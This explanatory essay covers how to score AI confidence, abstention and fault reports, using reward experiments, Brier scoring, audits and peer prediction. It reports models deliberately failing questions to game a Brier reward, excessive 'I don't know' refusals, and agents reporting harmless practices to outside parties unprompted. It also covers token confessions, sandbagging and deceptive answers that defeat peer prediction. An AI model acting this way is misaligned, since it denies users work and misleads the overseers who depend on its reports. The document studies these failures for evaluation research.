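Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state in each question how confident a model should be before answering. If this target is hidden, a model has to guess how heavily mistakes are penalized, and no single model can do best under every penalty. With a stated target, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and be careful about a drug dose. The researchers also want established tests to adopt the targets, because a separate test for honesty would do little good if developers still competed mainly on tests that reward guessing.

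*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same thresholds but scales the points differently. With a target of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. The difference between a correct answer and a mistake is always 1 point. In Kalai and colleagues' version, the difference is 2 points at a target of 0.5 and 10 points at 0.9, so mistakes at high targets can dominate an average over many questions.

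Neither version ensures that a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found that models have some ability to do this. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, they assigned a higher probability to the correct one 73–86% of the time. But models don't follow stated targets exactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39% without a target. With a target, it gave too little weight to its confidence and was somewhat too cautious.

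### Two rewards compared

Several experiments have compared a *two-way reward*, which treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, with a *three-way reward*, which treats it as better than a mistake but worse than a correct answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a mistake and, in the three-way version, 0 for abstaining. Under the three-way reward, a model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% confident. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three-way reward on other questions. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small models from 2024.

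| Model and test | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG (with documents to consult) | No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| | Two-way | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| | Three-way | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Two-way | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | No training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
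| | Two-way | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| | Three-way | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

The two-way reward nearly eliminated "I don't know". Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward always reduced mistakes by at least half, but it also reduced correct answers by varying amounts. On CRAG, Llama's correct answers fell by 3.7 points while its mistakes fell by 20.1 points. On Natural Questions, Qwen's correct answers fell by two thirds.

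Gao and colleagues consider this too cautious, and their own method, KARL, made both models answer more often. With KARL, Llama gave 42.7% correct answers and 16.7% wrong ones, and about 60% of the additional answers were correct. Answering increases the expected reward when the chance of being correct is above 50%, so Llama had indeed abstained more than its reward justified. Qwen gave 26.3% correct answers and 24.2% wrong ones with KARL, but only 43% of the additional answers were correct. If a mistake loses as much reward as a correct answer gains, Qwen was better off abstaining. KARL scores higher for both models on a reliability measure from earlier research, which weighs abstaining differently.

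Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut mistakes by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again, to 0.5, cut mistakes by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1 points, which Wei and colleagues call excessive abstention. But with a reward of 0.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Answers with 50–75% confidence should be right more often than wrong, so withholding them should lose more correct answers than mistakes. The second increase is still worthwhile if a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

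*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further and rewarded expressions of uncertainty as much as correct answers. Always abstaining would therefore maximize the reward. But after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in one test and 27.5% in another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The researchers think the easiest way for the model to earn the reward without changing much was to keep its confident answers and replace its doubtful ones with abstentions. If so, training that allowed larger changes might have produced a model that always abstained.

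### Stuck on "I don't know"

Excessive abstention can also come from the training method. These experiments with three-way rewards used GRPO, in which a model writes a group of responses to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". Abstaining scores higher in those groups, so training reinforces it. If the model abstains in every response, all responses earn the same reward and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". In one of their runs, the model soon abstained on every question.

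KARL rewards "I don't know" only if every answer in the group is wrong. If any answer is correct, it penalizes abstaining as much as a mistake. In the first stage of training, half of the examples use a two-way reward that scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, so the model learns nothing from groups without a correct answer. When the researchers used this reward for all examples in that stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't reverse this because the model never produced an "I don't know" to reward.

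A drawback of KARL is that it counts a question as known even if only one answer in the group is correct, so a model that is rarely right still does best by guessing. This may be why Llama made more mistakes with KARL than with the plain three-way reward.

Teaching a model by example to admit doubt can cause more needless abstention than rewarding it. R-Tuning trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, for which Wei and colleagues used questions the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, a model that had solved 83.0% of a set of school maths problems abstained on 91.3% of them. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7%.

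A fixed penalty also trains a model for only one level of caution, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. The paper's method trains a single model to follow different stated confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed.

### Caveats a reader can use

A reward for expressing doubt can encourage vague warnings such as "This code may contain errors", because they are easier to produce than specific ones such as "The loop may skip the last row". A reviewer needs the specific kind to know where to look.

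Grading can also reward a model for hedging every answer. Suppose a model answers, "Probably 1912, but I'm not sure." If the grader gives full credit when 1912 is right and counts the answer as an abstention when it is wrong, the model scores best by adding the caveat every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstention) leave out hedging and degrees of doubt.

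Researchers have found several ways to identify useful criticism. In McAleese and colleagues' study, contractors had a description of the planted bug and checked whether the critique caught it, so a general call for more testing would not count. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model revises its answer after reading a critique, and the researchers keep the critique for training only if the revised answer is correct. They also check that the critique was relevant and useful, since the model might have corrected its mistake without help from a vague critique.

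An "I don't know" comes with no explanation to check, but researchers can check whether the model abstains on the right questions. Wei and colleagues' three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time on a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, compared with 24.0% overall, so its abstentions gave some indication of how hard a question was.

A specific doubt can still be wrong. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent reviewed a simpler program's verdicts on 60 transactions and did not improve them overall. It often gave coherent reasons even when it changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Asking for evidence may help more than asking for reasons. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), AI models test other models and judge the transcripts. The judge must quote relevant passages before assessing them, and Anthropic reports that it invents far fewer details as a result.

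### Agents that report other people

Anthropic also used Petri to study whether AI agents report wrongdoing by others. The agents did routine tasks in fictional organisations, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and some of the files contained evidence of misconduct. Some agents tried to disclose it without being asked, sometimes even when the supposed misconduct was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

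Anthropic suggests that the models were responding partly to the structure of the story. The harmless cases resembled scandals, so agents would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary office work. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri an open source tool for automated AI model safety* reports that the decision to disclose depended heavily on how much autonomy the agent had and how far the organisation's leaders were involved. Leaders' involvement is a good reason to report real misconduct outside the organisation, but it doesn't make a harmless practice, such as putting sugar in candy, any more harmful.

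The testing model's messages sometimes included leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, which could also prompt a report. These questions tested whether the agent would respond to a hint rather than whether it would report on its own, so Anthropic revised the instructions to reduce them. The judge raised false alarms too, occasionally marking a transcript as misaligned behavior when its instructions ruled that out. Adding milder categories, such as "disappointing behavior", seemed to help by giving the judge another place to record problems, though this was only observed informally.

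These examples show that false alarms happen but not how often. In a separate Anthropic experiment that included innocent models as controls, a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models that were trying to commit sabotage and flagged neither of two benign ones. That is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

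When real wrongdoing is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most accusations false. To be reasonably confident that an agent's rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test it on about 300 innocent cases and get no false alarms.

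## How the quality of reports can be scored

Rewarding good reports or comparing two inspectors requires a score that combines hits, misses and false alarms. The choice of score can determine who ranks higher.

Suppose three people, A, B and C, review the same 100 tasks, ten of which contain a fault. Eight of the faults are minor and two are serious, each doing as much harm as ten minor ones. A reports all 100 tasks. B reports only the eight with minor faults. C reports 12 tasks, of which two have serious faults, five have minor faults and five have nothing wrong.

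| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10% | 100% | 58% |
| Recall | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Severity caught | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| Severity caught, minus 0.2 per false alarm | 10 | 8 | 24 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of them is low, so A gains little from his perfect recall. F1 still puts B first, although her reports look just like token confessions. B beats C on both measures, so any score that uses only precision and recall, and rewards both, will rank B above C however it weights them.

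The last row of the table gives 10 points for each serious fault, 1 for each minor one and −0.2 for each false alarm. C now comes first by a wide margin, and even A does better than B.

### Who should set the weights

The ranking depends on the weights, though less than one might expect. If a serious fault is worth w points and a false alarm costs c, the scores are

A: 2w + 8 − 90c

B: 8

C: 2w + 5 − 5c

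With w = 10, C comes first whenever the penalty for a false alarm is between about 0.035 and 3.4 points. Below that range, the effort of checking false alarms hardly counts, and A wins by catching three more minor faults. Above it, the penalty for C's five false alarms outweighs her two serious finds, and B wins. With c = 0.2, C beats B as long as a serious fault counts more than twice as much as a minor one. People who disagree about the exact weights can therefore still agree that C did best. The order of A and B is more sensitive to the weights, since A falls behind B if w drops below 9.

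Reporters shouldn't set the weights. Laufer and Grupen include exaggerated urgency among the threats to reporting systems, because people who want priority have a reason to overstate a problem. Reporters labelled every curl vulnerability critical for a similar reason. The reader knows how much work a check takes, but someone else may suffer from a missed fault. A hospital manager who sets the weights alone might penalise false alarms too heavily, since they take up her staff's time while patients bear most of the harm from misses. It would be better for patients or a regulator to help choose the weights before the reports arrive.

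OpenAI uses a similar calculation for an AI system that reviews code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want it to show a comment only when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost. If the comment is correct with probability p, a correct one saves S, a human check costs V and a false alarm does further damage F, the comment is worth showing when

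pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F)

With V = F = 1, a bug that would cause a loss of 39 is worth mentioning once its probability reaches 5%, while a bug that would cause a loss of 3 has to reach 50%. For a typo that would cause a loss of 0.5, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should leave it out even when certain it is there. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

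OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. Users can change this balance with written instructions, asking for anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. The company tolerates more false alarms in checks during training, since no person has to read them. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained against an over-sensitive checker may become too cautious.

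### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A report of only "fault" or "no fault" doesn't show how sure the reporter is. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score stated probabilities, which he applied to weather forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where 1 means that the fault exists and 0 that it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

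Suppose a reporter believes that a task is faulty with probability p, and states q. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if there is a fault and q² if there isn't. On average she expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she states. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so she does best by stating exactly what she believes. If she believes 10% but says 50% to be on the safe side, she expects to lose an extra 0.16.

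Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain difference between the stated probability, q, and the truth. Someone who believed 10% would then expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8q, and would do best to say 0%.

*Proper scoring rules* give people the best expected score when they state their true beliefs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also lists the logarithmic score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to what happened. A reporter who gives a real fault a probability of 0% gets an infinite penalty, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score therefore discourages people more strongly from dismissing rare dangers, but one careless answer of 0% can ruin an otherwise good record.

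The Brier score also makes blanket hedging unattractive. The penalties below are totals for the same 100 tasks.

| Stated probability of a fault | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% for every task | 90 |
| 50% for every task | 25 |
| 0% for every task | 10 |
| 10% for every task | 9 |
| C: 58% for her 12 reports, 3% for the rest | 5.8 |
| B: 100% for her eight reports, 0% for the rest | 2 |

The engineer who ends every design review with "there may be issues with the load" would have to give a probability with his warning. He would score worse than a colleague who always says 0% if he always said 50%, and only slightly better than that colleague if he always said 10%, the base rate.

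B still comes first, because she knows exactly which tasks are faulty and misstates only the two she wants to hide. Admitting them would reduce her penalty from 2 to zero. The Brier score thus gives each reporter a reason to be truthful, but it doesn't rank reporters by how useful they are.

The scorer can weight penalties by severity more safely by asking separately about serious faults and multiplying every score on that question by ten, whether or not there was a fault. If the scorer multiplied the penalty only when a serious fault turned up, someone who believed there was a 10% chance of one would do best to say 53%. Suppose C says 50% for four tasks, including the two with serious faults, and 0% for the rest. Her weighted penalty on this question is 10, compared with B's 20. Even if C loses another 5.8 points on the minor faults and B loses none, her total penalty is still lower.

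### When failing on purpose pays

The argument for the Brier score assumes that the reporter can't influence what she predicts. That is true of weather forecasters but not of a programmer who estimates whether her own code has a bug. She could add a bug and predict it with complete confidence.

Language models have learned to do something like this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence. When they rewarded Qwen 2.5 3B only by the Brier score, it got almost every question wrong in all four sets of questions. A model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, whereas an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.24.

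The remedy is to reward correct answers as well. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the researchers subtract k times the Brier penalty, a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 1, this equals p², which increases with p, so the model always gains by trying harder. With k = 2, it is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model does better by deliberately failing difficult questions.

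| Correct answers on a modified set of HotpotQA questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The losses with k = 2 were proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. But with the same reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems and hardly changed on another, so a developer who tried k = 2 on only the second set would have missed the problem.

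In confession training, the reward for the answer encourages the model to do its task well. If a developer made the reward for the confession much larger, the model could in principle earn more total reward by failing in a way that is easy to confess.

Tan and colleagues also connect proper scoring rules with the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A weighted average of the rewards at every possible target gives a proper scoring rule, and the weights determine which one. Some of these rules penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence. All of them favor honesty in theory, but trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. Choosing a rule therefore also means deciding which kind of mistake matters more.

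### Nobody checks the silent cases

All these scores require knowing the truth about all 100 tasks, but in practice the reader usually checks only the reports she receives. She can therefore measure their precision but not their recall. She can find out that B's eight reports are true and that five of C's are false, but not that B left out two serious faults. B's Brier penalty would be zero whether or not B admitted those faults, so honesty would no longer improve B's score.

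Companies that review code get around this by measuring recall against problems that somebody has found. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) measures an AI reviewer's recall as its share of the suggestions that programmers adopted, whether from people or from the AI, so a bug that everybody missed doesn't affect the figure. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested their reviewer's recall on problems that people had already confirmed. They acknowledge that this test can't show whether any new findings are correct.

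OpenHands also counts precision as perfect whenever the AI reviewer makes no suggestions. That is reasonable if the code has no faults, but it rewards silence if the code has some. Suppose the reviewer makes no suggestions on 90 of 100 code changes, and programmers adopt half of its suggestions on each of the other ten. Its average precision would be 95%.

Several methods can supply some of the missing information.

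| Method | Failures it helps to expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of silent cases | Silence, token confessions | Rare faults, if the sample is small |
| Seeded faults | Silence, careless searching | Faults unlike the seeds |
| Matched sound cases | Over-reporting, false confessions | Omissions |
| Checking for the worst known fault | Token confessions, vague hedging | Padding |
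| Credit for each verified claim | Padding, vague hedging | Omissions |
| Track records | Habitual false alarms | Changes in behavior, new identities |
| Peer prediction | Uninformative reports nobody can verify | Faults that everybody hides |

### Random audits

The most direct way to measure omissions is to examine a random sample of the cases that nobody reported. The American hospital audit described earlier did much the same. It took its list of harmful events from HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, for which reviewers examined the medical records of a random sample of 770 Medicare patients in two stages.

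An audit can also show whether reporters find the most serious faults. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm. Weighting the events by severity would therefore have barely improved the hospitals' recall.

Audits can be compared only if they define a report the same way. HHS OIG's earlier audit, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reports covered 14% of harmful events. The later figure of 35–51% also includes events that hospitals discovered in other ways, so the increase is poor evidence that staff became more willing to report. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the events that hospitals recorded, and real-time monitoring had flagged 40%.

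Audits need many checks to find serious faults when those faults are rare. B is silent about 92 tasks, two of which contain serious faults. An auditor who checks nine of the 92 at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one of those faults. If this happens in ten separate months, the chance of catching her at least once rises to about 87%. For the average penalty for hiding a fault to equal the fault's weight, the penalty when caught would have to be about ten times that weight. That is harsh on someone who honestly overlooked the fault, so an organisation might prefer to use audits to estimate recall for a whole team.

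Reporters can't predict a random sample, but they can affect what the auditor finds. A nurse who leaves an error out of the chart also hides it from a chart review. The auditor should choose the sample after the reports are in, since people will be more careful with a case they know she will check.

### Seeded faults

Planting known faults takes less work because the tester already knows what to look for. Airports do this every day with software that projects X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives onto images of passengers' bags, then tells the security officer when a threat was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum rate have to retrain and pass a test before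 they can resume screening.

The method is reliable only if the planted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the extra missed threats in the sample, the researchers found that 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

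If officers recognised every one of these unrealistic images, their detection rate for the others would be about 82% instead of 88%. That is still high, but the gap could widen if officers learned to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Similarly, a programmer might learn that planted bugs always appear in recently edited files.

According to *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, a recall of about 30%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what appears to be the same experiment, and adds that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none. These counts may understate the reviewers' ability, since a reviewer who has found two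 fatal errors has little reason to list the rest.

Testers can also use seeds to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose they plant 20 faults, and reporters find 15 of these and 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 40 real faults and about 10 remain. But if reporters found only half of the real faults, there were 60 and 30 remain. The estimate is too low when planted faults are easier to find than real ones. This difference was extreme for the model that rejected 89% of planted mistakes but only 27% of those it would make itself.

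Planted faults may also change how people search. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L, and the T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when 50 trials that always contained a T were added to 250 ordinary ones, raising the T's overall frequency to 25%. They also found more when given a separate block of extra trials, half of which contained a T. False alarms remained below 2.2%.

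The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When students looked for both a T and an O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew attention to the features of that letter and did not make students inspect more of the screen. Becker and colleagues studied a far simpler task than reviewing a contract or a computer program, but if their results carry over, a company that plants only arithmetic errors could make its reviewers better at catching those errors without helping them notice fraud.

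Testers also have to keep planted faults from doing harm. The airport software tests screeners without putting a gun in a real bag. A hospital should not plant a wrong dose in a patient's drip, but it could add a fictitious chart to the ones a reviewer checks. A software company has to remove every planted bug before release.

### Sound cases and the worst fault

A test that contains only faults can't distinguish a careful reporter from one who reports everything. For each planted fault, the tester can include a nearly identical case without it, then score the reporter by the share of faults she catches minus the share of sound cases she flags. Someone who reports every case scores 100% − 100% = 0, the same as someone who reports none.

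Barak and colleagues tested confessions on both faulty and sound cases, as described earlier. The main difficulty is establishing that a case is sound. CriticGPT helped contractors find substantial problems in some answers that other contractors had rated flawless. A tester who had treated those answers as sound would have counted true reports of these problems as false alarms. Reporters may also notice that half of the test cases are faulty and report more readily than they would in ordinary work.

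A tester can detect token confessions by checking whether a report names the worst fault the tester knows about. Barak and colleagues' judge looked for one specific misbehavior in each test. It also distinguished confessions that called the misbehavior a failure from those that only mentioned it, for example as an uncertainty.

B would fail such a test no matter how many minor faults she listed. Admitting a serious fault under "uncertainties" would earn less than full credit. But the tester has to define the fault well. A definition of sandbagging, for example, has to include the motive.

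A would pass, because his 100 reports include everything. To catch him, the tester could limit the number of reports she reads and ask reporters to put the most important ones first. If A's reports are in random order, the first 12 will contain on average 3.4 points' worth of faults and about 11 false alarms, for a net score of 1.2, while C's 12 reports will still score 24.

### Credit for verified claims

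Length is a poor sign of quality. McAleese and colleagues note that a model can usually raise its ratings for completeness and for finding a planted bug by writing a long critique that covers many points. Judges may also favor long confessions. In Laufer and Grupen's hotline data, the spam reports were longer than the true ones.

A scorer can instead give credit for each verified claim, weighted by the severity of the problem, and subtract points for each false one. Repetition and general warnings would earn nothing because they add no new claims to verify.

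Reporters might then split one fault into several claims. A programmer could file five reports about the same missing check because it affects five pages, just as a bank can file 100 reports about one fraud. The scorer should give credit only once for each underlying cause. She also needs a policy for honest suspicions that nobody can confirm. If these earn nothing and take time to write, people will stop reporting them, including some that might have led to an important discovery.

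Verifying reports is the most demanding part of scoring them. OpenAI gives its reviewer access to the whole codebase and lets it run code, which helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms in human evaluations. It is easier to measure whether anyone acted on a report. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

That isn't the same as a precision of 52.7%, since a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, or ignore a correct one because a deadline is near. A reviewer rewarded for adopted suggestions could also make mostly easy ones, such as giving a variable a clearer name.

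### Track records

A single report is often hard to judge, but a reporter's earlier reports can help the reader decide what to check first. This could keep a reliable warning from waiting behind many unreliable ones, though it won't make anyone act on it.

The percentage of a person's reports that are true doesn't mean much when they have filed only a few. Suppose 15% of all reports are true. The reader could treat everyone as though they had already filed 20 reports, three of them true. Someone whose first two reports are true gets an estimate of 5 out of 22, or 23%. Someone with 40 true reports out of 100 gets 43 out of 120, or 36%, so the reader should open this person's next report first.

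The airport tests show how such records work in practice, and they measure missed threats rather than the precision of reports. But short records can lead to unfair decisions. If an officer who truly detects 88% of planted threats sees 50 in a month, she has about a 3% chance of detecting fewer than 80% of them. If every officer who fell below 80% were sent for retraining, an airport with 300 officers like her would send about ten each month because of bad luck.

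A record based only on precision would make B the most trusted of the three reporters, and it could make people afraid to spoil a good record. A 10% chance that a bridge will collapse is well worth reporting, yet nine out of ten such reports would be false alarms. If reporters state probabilities, the Brier score solves this problem, because a 10% warning that proves false receives a penalty of only 0.01.

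Someone could also build a good record with easy reports and then take advantage of the reader's trust. Occasional random checks of even the most reliable reporters would limit this. Where people can open a new account whenever their record is bad, as they could on HackerOne, the reader has to give newcomers low priority, which delays reports from the honest ones.

### Scoring reports against each other

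When nobody can establish the truth in time to reward reporters, *peer prediction* can instead score a report by how much it helps to predict what other reporters say.

Suppose two inspectors examine a bridge. A third party, called the expert, initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the second inspector will report a crack. After reading the first inspector's report of a crack, the expert raises this to 70%. The first inspector's score is the natural logarithm of the expert's new probability for what the second inspector actually reports, minus the natural logarithm of the old probability. If the second inspector also reports a crack, the score is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. If the second inspector reports no crack, it is ln(0.3/0.8), or about −0.98.

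An inspector who reports a crack in every bridge, or always writes that there may be issues, will score about zero once the expert knows his habits, because his reports don't change the prediction. Peer prediction can therefore discourage over-reporting and vague hedging even if nobody inspects the bridge again.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the method to language models. In theory, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The researchers show that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when these beliefs differ, if there are enough varied participants and experts.

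The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model was about one sixtieth of Llama's size. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

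Surprisingly, the method often worked better with a weak expert. A weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the first participant, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, answers with higher scores were somewhat more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.19). With an expert of 7 billion parameters, about as large as the largest participant, they were less likely to be correct (−0.16), and an ordinary judge of the same size did much better (0.24). Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one of the measures can only be right or wrong, but this doesn't explain why the correlation was negative with the larger expert.

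The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Scoring the answers took 20–80 hours of computing on specialised chips, compared with 10–30 for an ordinary judge. A developer can test different experts on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on one.

Peer prediction is vulnerable when many reporters mislead in the same way. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. If every worker on a site keeps quiet about the same supervisor, one worker's silence predicts the others' well. Several copies of a language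 model with the same flaw could cause the same problem without coordinating.

All the participants in these experiments could attempt the exam questions, but often only one person can see a fault. If only the first inspector looked under the bridge, she may be right about the crack and still lose 0.98 points because her colleague didn't see it. Honest reports would still earn points on average if she knew how often colleagues overlook such cracks, but few organisations have enough past reports to estimate that for a rare and serious fault.
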